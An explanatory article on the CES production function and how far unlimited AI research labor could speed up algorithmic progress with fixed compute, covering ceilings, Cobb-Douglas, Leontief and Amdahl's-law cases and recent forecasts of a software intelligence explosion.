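# How much can unlimited cognitive labor speed up AI research when compute is fixed?

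## What is the question, and what is a CES production function?

AI systems improve partly because companies train them on more computer chips, and partly because researchers find better algorithms, which get the same performance out of less computing. The main inputs to the search for better algorithms are cognitive labor (the thinking and coding, whether people or AI systems do it) and research compute (the computing power available for experiments). So far, laboratories have increased both by hiring researchers and buying chips. AI systems that can do research would let cognitive labor grow faster than research compute, because a company can copy software in minutes but has to wait for a factory to make chips.

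If a laboratory had unlimited AI researchers, as capable and fast as one likes, but no additional chips for experiments, how much faster would its algorithms improve? The answer affects whether a "software intelligence explosion" could happen. In this feedback loop, AI systems improve AI algorithms, which yield better AI systems, and progress accelerates without new hardware. If fixed compute limits research to a few times its present speed, the loop can accelerate progress only to a limited extent.

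The question became prominent in 2025. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett of the research group Epoch AI argued in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that an acceleration driven by software alone would stall for lack of compute to run experiments. Tom Davidson of the research organization Forethought replied in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which he calls a rough research note. He argued that there was a good chance compute would not slow such an explosion until its late stages.

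The premise has since become less hypothetical. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company's researchers contribute code faster and run more experiments with coding agents. It also warned that AI research has many potential bottlenecks, so overall progress would probably not speed up as much.

### Why experiments limit AI research

Machine learning researchers usually cannot tell by reasoning alone whether a new training method will work. They have to train a model with it and measure the result. Small tests give only part of the answer, because a method that helps a small model may not help a large one. Epoch AI points out that checking whether an algorithm scales well often takes a lot of compute.

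Budgets at three AI companies fit this picture, since each spent far more on exploration than on the final training runs of the models it released. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, and that only 9.6% of it paid for those final runs. The shares at two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, were 22.6% and 12.3%. The rest paid for experiments, but also for generating synthetic data and training models that were never released. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs, so research's share of the actual computation may be lower than its share of spending.

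Extra labor can still help when compute stays fixed. Forethought suggests that, with the same chips, many more researchers could think of better ideas, design better experiments, run them at smaller scale, stop them early and optimize every part of the software. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) likewise says that labor can substitute for running more experiments by designing and selecting them carefully.

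In an example with invented numbers, a laboratory has compute for 100 full-length runs, and one run in ten produces a real improvement, so it finds ten. If better screening of ideas raises the success rate to one in five, the same compute produces 20. If the researchers also learn to stop failing runs halfway through, each success uses three runs' worth of compute (one for itself and two for the four half-finished failures), and the total rises to about 33. If they knew in advance which ideas would work, they would find 100, ten times the original number. That is the limit of what better screening can do, and further gains would require making the successful runs smaller or more valuable.

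Skeptics also doubt that software alone can sustain an explosion because, as Forethought puts it on their behalf, ideas get harder to find. As researchers use up the easy ones, each further improvement takes more experiments, so progress would slow at a laboratory that already gets all it can from its compute.

If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. The number of useful experiments also doubles only if their size stays fixed. But the experiments that matter may be near-frontier ones, whose size is a set fraction (say 1%) of the largest training run, so they need more compute as models grow. Whitfill and Wu count such experiments by dividing research compute by training compute. A better algorithm doesn't change this ratio, because it makes both kinds of compute more productive in the same proportion. Skill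 at extrapolating from small runs does help. A laboratory that could learn what it needs from runs a thousandth the size of its largest could do a thousand times as many as if it needed full-size runs. Much of the disagreement is about how good AI researchers would be at this.

### The formula

A production function is a rule that takes amounts of inputs and returns an amount of output. Economists use such rules for factories, industries and whole countries. The one that Davidson applied to AI research is the CES production function, where the letters stand for "constant elasticity of substitution":

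Y = [αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

In the original setting, K is capital, meaning machines and buildings, L is labor, and Y is what the factory or country produces. Here K is research compute and L is cognitive labor from both people and AI systems. Whitfill and Wu, for example, add the number of human researchers to the number of AI copies that a laboratory can run. Running those copies also takes chips, but they count these separately as inference compute, and K includes only the compute used for experiments. The thought experiment with unlimited researchers in effect ignores the compute needed to run the AI workers.

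Y is research effort, the amount of effective research that the two inputs produce together. Forethought treats Y as the pace of AI software progress. Whitfill and Wu instead put research effort into a separate equation for how fast algorithms improve, which allows for ideas getting harder to find.

The share parameter α (γ in some papers) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight on compute, and labor gets the remaining weight. The substitution parameter ρ is the exponent that determines how well one input can replace the other.

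The CES formula is a kind of average. It raises each input to the power ρ, takes the weighted average of the results, and raises that average to the power 1/ρ. At ρ = 1 this gives the ordinary weighted average. As ρ falls, the result moves closer to the smaller of the two inputs. At ρ = −1 it is the harmonic mean. For example, if a car covers half the distance of a journey fast and half slowly, its average speed is the harmonic mean of the two speeds, which is closer to the slower speed because the slow half takes longer. Doubling both inputs doubles the output, whatever the values of α and ρ.

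Kenneth Arrow, Hollis Chenery, Bagicha Minhas and Robert Solow brought the function into general use in a 1961 paper, "Capital-Labor Substitution and Economic Efficiency". *The Origins of the CES Production Function* (2020) discusses it as a case of several people making a discovery at about the same time, and Embrey (2019), in *On the Benefits of Normalization in Production Functions*, traces a version back to Dickinson in 1954. The function was attractive because it left open how easily one input can replace another. The older Cobb-Douglas function and the Leontief function, which requires inputs in rigid proportions, both fix this in advance.

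### Complements and substitutes

The number in question is the elasticity of substitution, σ. It has a concrete meaning for a laboratory that buys both inputs and wants to keep its costs down. If wages rise relative to the price of compute, such a laboratory will use more compute per worker, and σ is the percentage by which that ratio rises for each 1% rise in relative wages. A σ near zero means that the laboratory can hardly change its mix at all. The exponent in the formula carries the same information in another form:

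σ = 1/(1−ρ), or the other way round, ρ = (σ−1)/σ

The table gives the conversion for four values, and the change in compute per worker if wages doubled relative to the price of compute.

| Elasticity of substitution σ | Substitution parameter ρ | Compute per worker after relative wages double |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.41 times as much |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 1.64 times as much |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 1.78 times as much |
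| 1 | 0 | 2 times as much |

The formula divides by zero at ρ = 0, so mathematicians use its limit there, which is the Cobb-Douglas function.

Economists call two inputs complements when σ is below 1 (so ρ is negative) and substitutes when σ is above 1 (so ρ is positive). In a bakery, bakers and oven space are complements. Extra bakers can shape loaves faster, burn fewer of them and keep the oven full, but every loaf still needs time in the oven, so a single oven cannot supply a city with bread however many bakers work at it. Gas ovens and electric ovens are substitutes, since a bakery that cannot get more gas ovens can keep expanding with electric ones.

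Inputs that economists call complements can still partly substitute for each other. With σ = 0.83, for example, one input can replace much of the other. A left shoe and a right shoe, which the word suggests in ordinary speech, are the extreme case of σ = 0, where a surplus of one is worth nothing. Epoch AI and Davidson both take seriously the possibility that labor and compute are complements in AI research. They disagree about how strong the complementarity is, and a small change in ρ matters a great deal.

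### Setting today's values to 1

The formula gives a number only once K and L have units, and the choice of units changes the result for a given α and ρ. In a laboratory with 1,000 researchers and 100,000 chips, where α = 0.5 and ρ = −0.2, a 1% increase in compute raises research effort by 0.28% if K is the number of chips. If K is instead the number of operations per second, at 10^15 for each chip, the same increase raises research effort by only 0.0004%.

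Embrey illustrates this with a goldsmith who uses 100 grams of gold at $40 a gram and one month of skilled labor at $4,000, and so spends half of the budget on each. With ρ = −0.5, the weight on gold that fits these facts is 10/11 if the goldsmith measures gold in grams and 1/101 if in tonnes. Except in the Cobb-Douglas case, a change of units can change the weight to any value between 0 and 1. Cantore and Levine (2012) conclude that nobody can calibrate or estimate these so-called share parameters without first making the units explicit.

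The remedy is to measure everything relative to a baseline, which economists call normalizing the function. De La Grandville introduced the idea in 1989. Klump, McAdam and Willman applied it to US data in *Factor Substitution and Factor Augmenting Technical Progress in the US* (2004) by fixing baseline values for output, inputs and each input's share of income. They note that without normalization, the weights have no clear interpretation because they depend on both the baseline and the elasticity of substitution. They later surveyed the literature in *The Normalized CES Production Function* (2012).

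For AI research, the natural baseline is the present. One unit of compute is all the compute the laboratory has for experiments today, and one unit of labor is all the cognitive labor it has today. Today's research effort then also equals 1, because the weights α and 1−α add up to 1. L = 10 means ten times today's labor, and Y is the speedup, or research effort as a multiple of its present level. This choice of units does not assume that compute and labor matter equally.

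With this convention, α is the percentage by which research effort would rise today if compute rose by 1%. This is compute's current share, s. If α is 0.5, for example, 1% more compute would give 0.5% more research effort. Forethought assumes 0.5 throughout, without estimating it.

Suppose cognitive labor rises tenfold while compute stays fixed, with α = 0.5 and ρ = −0.2. The compute term is 1^−0.2 = 1, and the labor term is 10^−0.2 ≈ 0.631. Their average is 0.8155, and raising that to the power 1/ρ = −5 gives 2.77, so research effort rises by a factor of about 2.8. If compute had also risen tenfold, research effort would have risen tenfold.

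Compute has become the scarcer input. A further 1% of compute would now raise research effort by 0.61%, up from 0.5% at the start, while a further 1% of labor would raise it by only 0.39%. The next tenfold increase in labor, to 100 times today's amount, therefore multiplies research effort by less than the first did. It raises research effort 2.2 times, to about 6.0. Each further tenfold increase multiplies it by a smaller factor, and research effort in this example never exceeds 32, however much labor the laboratory adds.

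## Why does unlimited labor give only a finite speedup?

The limit of 32 comes from the negative exponent. Raising labor to a power below zero is the same as dividing 1 by labor raised to a positive power, so the labor term shrinks as labor grows. At ρ = −0.2, a workforce 100,000 times today's has a labor term of 0.1, and one 10 billion times today's has a labor term of 0.01. As labor grows without bound, the term approaches zero and drops out of the sum:

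Y = [αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ) → [αK^ρ]^(1/ρ) = α^(1/ρ) × K

The remaining expression depends only on compute. If research compute stays at today's level, K = 1, and the ceiling is α^(1/ρ). Since 1/ρ = −σ/(1−σ), where σ is the elasticity of substitution, the ceiling can also be written as α^(−σ/(1−σ)). Davidson's example uses α = 0.5 and ρ = −0.2 (σ ≈ 0.83), so the exponent is −5 and the ceiling is 0.5^(−5) = 32.

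The ceiling is very sensitive to ρ because ρ appears in the exponent as 1/ρ. Halving ρ squares the ceiling. With α = 0.5, the ceiling is 5.7 at ρ = −0.4, 32 at ρ = −0.2 and 1,024 at ρ = −0.1.

The case of ρ = −1 is the easiest to picture. Suppose a research project takes two weeks, one for thinking and coding and one for running experiments. If the thinking and coding took no time, the project would take one week, so the laboratory would finish projects at twice the rate. The formula also gives 2, since 0.5^(−1) = 2. This is Amdahl's law, which limits how much faster a program can run when only part of it speeds up. When ρ is closer to zero, labor also replaces some of the compute, for example through better choices of experiment, so the maximum speedup is higher.

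The speedup has a ceiling only if ρ is negative. If ρ is zero or positive, research effort grows without bound as labor increases. As ρ falls toward minus infinity, the ceiling falls to 1, which means no speedup.

### Diminishing returns to labor

The marginal product of labor, the rate at which extra labor adds research effort, is (1−α) × (Y/L)^(1−ρ). In Davidson's example, research effort (Y) stays below 32 while labor (L) grows indefinitely, so Y/L and the marginal product both go to zero. If one unit of labor is today's whole workforce, the marginal product is 0.5 at today's inputs, 0.017 with 100 times today's labor, and 0.0002 with 10,000 times.

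This is a standard textbook result. Groth (2015), in *Lecture notes in macroeconomics*, proves it for an economy that accumulates machines while its number of workers stays fixed. When σ is below 1, output per worker approaches a finite limit and the marginal product of machines falls to zero. The same mathematics applies to AI research when labor grows and the number of chips stays fixed.

Groth also shows that with σ below 1, every level of output requires a minimum amount of each input, however much there is of the other. If the ceiling on the speedup is 32, a laboratory with unlimited researchers could match today's research effort with 1/32 of today's compute, or about 3%, but not with less. Readers who find a speedup of 32 hard to judge can instead ask whether such a laboratory could keep up its present pace after losing 97% of its experimental chips.

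### The speedup that remains from any starting point

The ceiling α^(1/ρ) is correct only if both inputs equal 1 at the start. A more general version works in any units and at any date. It uses compute's current share:

s = αK^ρ / [αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ]

This is compute's share of the bracket. It matches the earlier definition of s because a 1% rise in compute changes the compute term by about ρ%, and therefore the bracket by about s × ρ%. Raising the bracket to the power 1/ρ turns that into a change of about s%.

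With unlimited labor, only the compute term remains. The remaining speedup is therefore research effort at the ceiling divided by research effort now:

[αK^ρ]^(1/ρ) / [αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ) = s^(1/ρ)

The table follows Davidson's example as labor grows and compute stays fixed.

| Cognitive labor (today = 1) | Research effort (today = 1) | Compute's current share s | Remaining speedup s^(1/ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|
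| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 32 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 0.61 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 6.0 | 0.72 | 5.3 |
| 1,000 | 10.4 | 0.80 | 3.1 |
| 10,000 | 15.3 | 0.86 | 2.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 23.6 | 0.94 | 1.4 |

The second and fourth columns multiply to 32 in every row, apart from rounding. As labor becomes abundant, compute's share, s, rises toward 1, so labor's share, 1−s, falls toward zero. The remaining speedup falls toward 1.

Throughout the same table, α stays at 0.5 and ρ at −0.2, so even the two together can't be used to tell how much of the speedup the laboratory has already used up. Embrey shows that the weight in the formula equals an input's share only while the inputs keep their baseline proportions.

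The choice of units causes the same problem. For the laboratory with 1,000 researchers and 100,000 chips, the remaining speedup is about 530 if compute is measured in chips (s = 0.28) and about 10^17 if it is measured in operations per second (s = 0.0004). Both cases have α = 0.5 and ρ = −0.2, so using α alone would give a speedup of 32 in both. The two cases describe different laboratories, because extra compute barely helps in the second. A laboratory's managers could try to estimate s, which is roughly the percentage by which 1% more compute would speed up their research.

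In comments on a copy of Davidson's Forethought note, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that the model needs an assumption about the starting levels of its inputs. He imagined a world with the same compute but only one AI researcher, Bob, who thinks ten times slower than a typical employee of an AI company. People there could put ρ = −0.4 into the formula and conclude that billions of superintelligent AIs would speed up Bob's research only about fourfold. That conclusion is absurd, since real companies with ordinary employees already do research far more than four times as fast as Bob would.

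The formula with s includes that assumption. If a real laboratory has s = 0.5 and ρ = −0.2, and Bob supplies 1/10,000 of its labor, then compute's share in Bob's world is 0.14. Unlimited labor would speed up research there by a factor of about 21,000, mostly by catching up with the real laboratory. This fits Davidson's reply that an AI company in Bob's world would probably pay almost nothing for more compute, because Bob couldn't use what he already had. The elasticity implies a low ceiling only if extra compute is already quite valuable.

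Jones and Tonetti (2026) apply the same result to a whole economy in *Past Automation and Future A.I*. They find that if machines performed some tasks with infinite productivity, output would rise by a factor of s^(σ/(σ−1)), where s is the share of costs that goes to all the other tasks. This is the same expression, because σ/(σ−1) = 1/ρ and, under perfect competition, an input's share of costs equals the percentage by which output rises when that input rises 1%.

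Their estimated gains are small. Software accounts for about 2% of US GDP, and infinitely productive software would raise GDP by only about 2% at σ = 0.5. If cognitive tasks account for a third of GDP, infinite productivity in all of them would multiply output by 1.5 at σ = 0.5 and by 3.4 at σ = 0.75. Davidson's ceiling is higher because labor's share in his example is a half and his elasticity is 0.83. At that elasticity, even an unlimited input with a share of one third would give a speedup of 7.6.

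Jones and Tonetti also give a real example of an abundant input losing its share of income. In the US private business sector, payments to computers fell from about 4.3% of income around 2000 to about 3.0% recently, even though the amount of computing power grew enormously. They point out that this is what an elasticity below 1 predicts. In a laboratory with unlimited AI researchers and fixed chips, labor would be the abundant input, and its share would fall.

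### Unlimited compute with fixed labor

The CES function is symmetric in its two inputs, apart from their weights. If compute grows without bound and labor stays fixed, the compute term disappears instead, and research effort approaches (1−s)^(1/ρ) times its present level. The same ρ therefore limits the gain from increasing either input alone.

The two ceilings depend on each other because the shares add up to 1. If s = 0.7 and ρ = −0.2, unlimited labor gives a speedup of 0.7^(−5) ≈ 6, and unlimited compute gives 0.3^(−5) ≈ 410. When both shares are 0.5, both ceilings are 32. At this value of ρ, the ceilings can't both be below 32, because at least one share is always 0.5 or less. The ceiling is higher when the unlimited input is the one with the larger share.

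Suppose a skeptic of fast software progress accepts ρ = −0.2 but says that unlimited AI researchers would speed up research only sixfold. The skeptic must then also accept that the present staff, given unlimited chips, could do research about 410 times as fast. A skeptic who thinks both ceilings are low has to choose a more negative ρ. At ρ = −0.4, for example, equal shares give a ceiling of 5.7 for both. Only the ceiling for unlimited compute can be tested against history, because AI companies' compute has grown enormously.

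### More chips raise the ceiling

As labor grows without limit, research effort approaches α^(1/ρ) × K, so the ceiling is proportional to compute. Doubling compute raises the ceiling from 32 to 64 times today's research effort, and a tenfold increase raises it to 320 times.

Doubling the chips has a smaller effect when labor is also scarce. In Davidson's example, it raises research effort by 40% with today's workforce, by 81% with 10,000 times that workforce, and by 100% only with unlimited labor. The marginal product of compute rises from 0.5 with today's workforce to 32 with unlimited labor, so an additional chip would add 64 times as much research effort as it does today. A company that automated its research would therefore have a strong reason to buy more chips, and the ceiling would apply only while it couldn't get them.

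Because the ceiling is proportional to K, it matters what K measures. If research needs experiments of a fixed size, doubling the efficiency of algorithms doubles the ceiling, just as doubling the chips would. Forethought argues on this basis that the supply of experiments can grow even if the stock of chips is fixed.

The result is different if research needs near-frontier experiments. For this case, Whitfill and Wu multiply their ratio of research compute to training compute by a factor x, which represents how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller runs. If a company doubled both its research compute and the size of its largest training runs, the ceiling would not change. A tenfold increase in x would raise the ceiling tenfold. Whitfill and Wu treat x as a constant when they estimate the elasticity, but in this version increasing x is the main way better researchers could raise the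 ceiling without new chips.

### Faster and smarter researchers

Within the formula, the ceiling on speed still applies if the unlimited labor is smarter and faster than today's researchers, as many people expect AI systems to be. Forethought defines its maximum speed as one that holds however many AI researchers a laboratory adds, and however smart or fast they are.

Research effort approaches the same limit whether a laboratory adds more copies, faster copies or more talented ones, because all three enter as L. A copy that thinks ten times as fast does the work of ten copies, and a more talented researcher counts as the number of ordinary researchers it would take to achieve the same. As L grows, the labor term shrinks toward zero and research effort approaches its limit.

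In Whitfill and Wu's model, AI labor grows because better algorithms let a company run more copies of its AI on the same inference chips. The number of copies is algorithm quality times inference compute, divided by the compute that one copy needed at the start. Even if this number grows without limit, research effort stays below a fixed ceiling when σ is below 1. The model treats every unit of labor as equally good, which Whitfill and Wu list as a limitation.

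Better researchers can count as more labor, and a survey cited by Forethought gives a rough idea of how much. Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo asked eight AI researchers how much faster AI progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one, rather than its median one. The median answer was a factor of 6. If s starts at 0.5 and ρ is −0.2, getting the same speedup without improving quality would take 100 times as much labor. If ρ is −0.4, the speedup can't exceed 5.7, regardless of the amount or quality of labor. Eight people's guesses are weak evidence, but they are hard to reconcile with an elasticity that low.

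Smarter researchers could also change the formula's other parts. Jones and Tonetti write their production function with one multiplier on labor and another on capital, and they note that economists have long been unsure which one a better computer should raise. It is similarly unclear how to count better researchers. Writing code faster adds to labor, but learning twice as much from every hour of chip time could instead be counted as doubling the effective amount of compute, which would double the ceiling.

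Adding the gain from better experiment design to K risks counting it twice. Better design is one of the main ways labor replaces compute, so ρ may already reflect it, which would leave nothing to add to K. But as Forethought points out, economists estimate ρ mostly from changes in the number of workers, not from workers becoming smarter or faster. If intelligence saves compute in ways that extra workers don't, such estimates will give too low a ceiling.

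## What happens in the Cobb-Douglas and Leontief cases?

At ρ = 0 the CES formula involves a division by zero, but its value settles on a definite number as ρ approaches zero. For a very small ρ, K^ρ is approximately 1 + ρ ln K (where ln is the natural logarithm), and L^ρ is approximately 1 + ρ ln L. Their weighted average is therefore

αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ ≈ 1 + ρ[α ln K + (1−α) ln L]

The logarithm of 1 plus a small number is roughly that small number, here ρ[α ln K + (1−α) ln L]. Raising the average to the power 1/ρ divides its logarithm by ρ, so ρ cancels:

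ln Y = α ln K + (1−α) ln L, or Y = K^α × L^(1−α)

This is the Cobb-Douglas function, a weighted geometric mean of the two inputs. With compute at today's level, K = 1 and research effort is L^(1−α), which grows without limit as labor grows.

In the Cobb-Douglas case, though, the speedup grows slowly as labor increases. Speeding up research by a factor of S takes S^(1/(1−α)) times today's labor. At α = 0.5, a tenfold speedup takes 100 times today's labor, and a hundredfold speedup takes 10,000 times. At α = 0.7, they take about 2,150 times and 4.6 million times.

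In the Cobb-Douglas case, compute limits research, but the limit does not tighten as the laboratory adds labor. The marginal product of labor still falls toward zero. At α = 0.5, it is 0.05 with 100 times today's labor and 0.005 with 10,000 times. Even so, each tenfold increase in labor multiplies research effort by the same factor (3.2 at α = 0.5), whereas in Davidson's example with ρ = −0.2 the factor kept shrinking. Compute's current share also stays at α however much labor the laboratory adds.

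The Cobb-Douglas case is worth taking seriously partly because it describes long-run economic growth well. To explain this, Forethought cites a hypothesis that Charles Jones published in 2003. On this hypothesis, firms can't make good use of extra workers without extra machines in the short run, so ρ is low. Over time they invent production methods that suit the new mix of inputs, and ρ moves closer to zero. Davidson adds that AI researchers who think fast might reorganize a laboratory in days or weeks. His best guess is that ρ is between −0.2 and 0.

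### How different is "slightly negative" from zero?

With equal weights (α = 0.5), the ceiling is 2 to the power 1/|ρ|, which rises steeply as ρ approaches zero and reaches about 10^30 at ρ = −0.01. The table uses the same weights and shows research effort as it approaches the ceiling with compute fixed.

| Cognitive labor (today = 1) | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.1 | ρ = −0.01 | ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
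| 10 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 6.0 | 7.7 | 9.7 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 10.4 | 17.6 | 29.8 | 31.6 |
| 100,000 | 19.9 | 65.6 | 268 | 316 |
| 10 billion | 30.5 | 395 | 51,600 | 100,000 |
| Unlimited | 32 | 1,024 | about 10^30 | no ceiling |

The other rows show that no laboratory could tell ρ = −0.01 from ρ = 0. The last row differs because there is a ceiling at ρ = −0.01 and none at ρ = 0, but reaching even half of that ceiling would take about 10^216 times today's labor, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. It is therefore more useful to ask how far below zero ρ is, and how much labor will actually be available, than whether labor and compute are complements at all.

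Between these two cases, when ρ is slightly below zero and compute is fixed, the logarithm of research effort falls short of the Cobb-Douglas value by about |ρ|/2 × α(1−α) × (ln L)². This shortfall is negligible at first and then grows quickly. With equal weights, research effort is about half the Cobb-Douglas value at roughly 200 times today's labor if ρ = −0.2, at 1,700 times if ρ = −0.1, and at 17 billion times if ρ = −0.01.

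Two forecasting models differ on this choice. The AI Futures Model, which Eli Lifland helped build, has a median ρ of −0.15 between labor and compute, which implies a ceiling of about 100 with equal weights. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a note by Thomas Kwa of the AI evaluation organization METR, uses Cobb-Douglas instead. Kwa reports Lifland's objection that Cobb-Douglas implausibly implies infinitely fast progress from infinite compute and a fixed staff.

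Kwa has two answers, the first being that it may not be so implausible. Kwa thinks that with infinite compute, developers would need only days to weeks to build superintelligent AI, a speedup of 100 to 1,000 times, and could then develop algorithms in months that would otherwise take humans billions of years. The initial speedup is finite, though, and with equal weights a ceiling of 100 to 1,000 corresponds to a ρ between −0.15 and −0.1, close to Lifland's value. Only the later speedup, from billions of years to months, really requires Cobb-Douglas.

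The other answer is that the choice hardly affects the forecast, because the ratio of labor to compute changes only by a factor of 10 to 100 over the period the model covers. This is true only near the lower end of that range. If labor rises tenfold relative to compute, research effort rises by a factor of 2.9 at ρ = −0.15 and 3.2 under Cobb-Douglas. If labor rises a hundredfold, research effort rises by a factor of 6.8 at ρ = −0.15 and 10 under Cobb-Douglas, which makes the Cobb-Douglas forecast almost 50% higher.

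### Substitutes

If labor and compute are substitutes, the labor term grows without limit instead of shrinking, and research effort eventually rises in proportion to labor, approaching (1−α)^(1/ρ) × L. At α = 0.5 and ρ = 0.5, for example, 100 times today's labor gives a speedup of 30, compared with 10 under Cobb-Douglas. One of the two elasticities that Whitfill and Wu estimate, σ = 2.58, is in this range. With equal shares today, it implies that a laboratory that lost all its experimental chips could still do about a third of its present research. That seems far too high for a real laboratory, although Forethought mentions that it could be true in principle, since unlimited AI researchers could simulate the experiments by doing a neural network's arithmetic in their heads.

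### Leontief: the scarcer input sets the pace

At the other extreme, ρ falls toward minus infinity and σ toward zero. Suppose K = 1, L = 2 and ρ = −50. The compute term is 1, while the labor term is 2^−50, or about a quadrillionth, so labor has practically no effect on the sum. Research effort is α^(−1/50), which is 1.014 at α = 0.5 and 1.047 at α = 0.1. As ρ falls further, the exponent 1/ρ goes to zero, and any positive number to the power zero is 1. The share parameter drops out and the formula becomes

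Y = min(K, L)

This is the Leontief function. If both inputs start at 1 and the laboratory uses all of each, the ceiling is 1, so no amount of extra labor speeds up research.

The result changes if the laboratory has idle chips. Suppose it has enough compute for 100 experiments a month, but its staff can prepare only 60. Additional labor raises the number of experiments until it reaches 100, a speedup of 1.67, and then has no further effect. Setting both inputs to 1 today would hide this slack, because K and L would then be equal in min(K, L), with neither in excess. The slack can't be calculated from s^(1/ρ) either. An extra chip adds nothing while compute is idle, so s is zero. In the Leontief case 1/ρ is also zero, and zero to the power zero has no definite value. The idle capacity would have to be measured directly.

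Managers can check whether their own laboratory fits the Leontief case by asking whether 1% more chips would help with the same staff, and whether 1% more staff would help with the same chips. In the Leontief case, at most one answer is yes. If both answers are yes, the laboratory has some room for substitution, although the answers don't show how much. Whitfill and Wu's other estimate, which is based on the number of near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, is statistically indistinguishable from σ = 0, the Leontief case.

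### A Leontief limit on working in parallel

Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, applies the Leontief form to a different pair of inputs in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). He argues that "effective research inputs" equal the smaller of raw research inputs, such as researchers and compute, and what he calls parallelization technology, meaning the tools and methods for dividing up research, coordinating the parts, carrying them out at the same time and combining the results.

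The argument starts from a difference between goods and ideas. A factory owner who doubles every input can at least double output, but two research teams that do the same work produce only one discovery, because a second copy of an algorithm adds nothing. Extra researchers therefore help only if someone can find different, useful work for them to do at the same time.

Trammell gives the example of engineers trying to raise a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers would double it within ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds. A good enough simulator of the production line would let them run some of those tests in parallel. Such a simulator is a parallelization technology, as are the "agent teams" that Anthropic developed, in which many AI agents coordinate their work on one project.

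Trammell sees two obstacles to working in parallel in AI research. First, training runs and experiments contain computations that have to wait for earlier ones. More chips let researchers run more experiments at once, but only better technology, such as faster chips, shortens each one. Second, researchers have to avoid duplicating each other's plans, learn from each other's results and combine their work. This coordination may be much easier for AI researchers than for people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment logs immediately. Trammell expects that switching from human to AI researchers could bring a large one-time increase in how many can usefully work together, but not an unlimited one.

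This limit is separate from the ceiling that fixed compute imposes. It would hold even if labor and compute were perfect substitutes, and buying more chips of the same speed wouldn't remove it. It may not be holding research back at present. Trammell thinks a lack of raw inputs has typically been the bigger obstacle, as in the laboratory with idle chips, where adding the scarce input helps until the slack is gone, though nobody knows how much slack there is.

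Parallelization technology, unlike a stock of chips, can improve through research. Trammell distinguishes three cases by how fast it improves. If it keeps up with the growth of research inputs, the standard models of an intelligence explosion still apply. If it grows more slowly than the inputs but faster than technology in general, the explosion still happens but takes longer. If it supports only ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making progress accelerate indefinitely.

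The proposal applies mainly to the number of researchers. Trammell notes that AI systems could also speed up research by becoming smarter and by thinking less alike, since today's copies share the same biases. He suggests that quantum mechanics may have advanced faster with Einstein and Niels Bohr than with a hundred copies of Einstein. He also proposes giving growing populations of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed time. The point where extra agents mostly duplicate each other's work would show where the limit lies.

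### Amdahl's law

At ρ = −1 (σ = 0.5), with compute fixed at 1, the CES formula becomes

Y = 1/[α + (1−α)/L]

As labor grows, the second term in the bracket approaches zero and the speedup approaches its ceiling of 1/α. The formula is the general form of Amdahl's law, which goes back to a 1967 paper by Gene Amdahl. Computer engineers usually write the law as 1/(1−f+f/S), the speedup of a whole job when a fraction f of it becomes S times faster. The two formulas match if f is labor's weight, 1−α, and S is the factor by which labor increases.

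*AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (2025) applies the law to scientific progress. If AI does 40% of the work 90 times as fast, the total speedup is about 1.65, and infinitely fast AI would raise that only to 1.67. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same law to work with AI assistants, where the novel part of each task is the part that doesn't speed up. It also mentions a counterpoint from 1988, Gustafson's law, which starts from the observation that people can use faster machines to tackle bigger problems instead of finishing the old ones sooner. A laboratory with abundant AI labor could similarly choose projects that need a lot of thought and little compute. In CES terms, that would be a reason to expect a ρ above −1.

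Amdahl's law literally describes a laboratory's output only if its chips sit idle during thinking and coding. In the earlier example, a project took one week of thinking and coding, then one week of experiments. If the laboratory works on one project at a time, its chips are idle every other week, and instant thinking doubles its output by filling those gaps. If it already prepares the next project while the current experiments run, its chips are always busy. Faster thinking then shortens the wait for each result but completes no more projects per month, so the speedup in output is 1. The doubling therefore comes from using idle compute, as in the Leontief case with slack.

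The same number follows from Leontief tasks if a worker can move freely between them. Suppose every project needs fixed amounts of coding and other work, with no substitution between the two, and a researcher spends half of each week on coding. If coding takes no time, the researcher can spend the entire week on the other work and finish twice as many projects. In general, if coding takes a fraction f of the time and becomes S times faster, each project takes 1−f+f/S times as long as before. This is Amdahl's law again, with the speedup capped at 1/(1−f), even though σ is zero.

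METR's timelines note uses this version for the tasks within AI research. People work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so automating a fraction f of tasks multiplies labor by 1/(1−f). Kwa guesses that f was between 0.25 and 0.5 in January 2026, which gives a factor of 1.33 to 2. At 99% automation, the factor is 100. The model then combines labor with compute through Cobb-Douglas. If labor's exponent is 0.2, near the middle of Kwa's range, 100 times the labor speeds up research by a factor of about 2.5 with the same chips. The speedup has no ceiling as f approaches 1, but the gains from labor alone are small.

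### When savings on labor can buy compute

Both σ = 0.5 and σ = 0 give the ceiling in Amdahl's law because the two cases hold different things fixed. In the CES version (σ = 0.5), the laboratory can't add to the scarce input, whereas in the Leontief version (σ = 0) the researcher can add to it by moving hours from coding to other work.

A laboratory could do the same with money. Suppose it has a fixed budget, buys both inputs at given prices and divides its spending to get the most research. Compute's share of spending then equals s. If AI makes labor almost free, the laboratory can spend its entire budget on compute, so it can buy 1/s times as much as before. The ceiling is proportional to compute, so it rises by the same factor:

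s^(−σ/(1−σ)) × 1/s = s^(−1/(1−σ))

The table compares the two ceilings at s = 0.5, where the fixed-budget ceiling is always twice as high.

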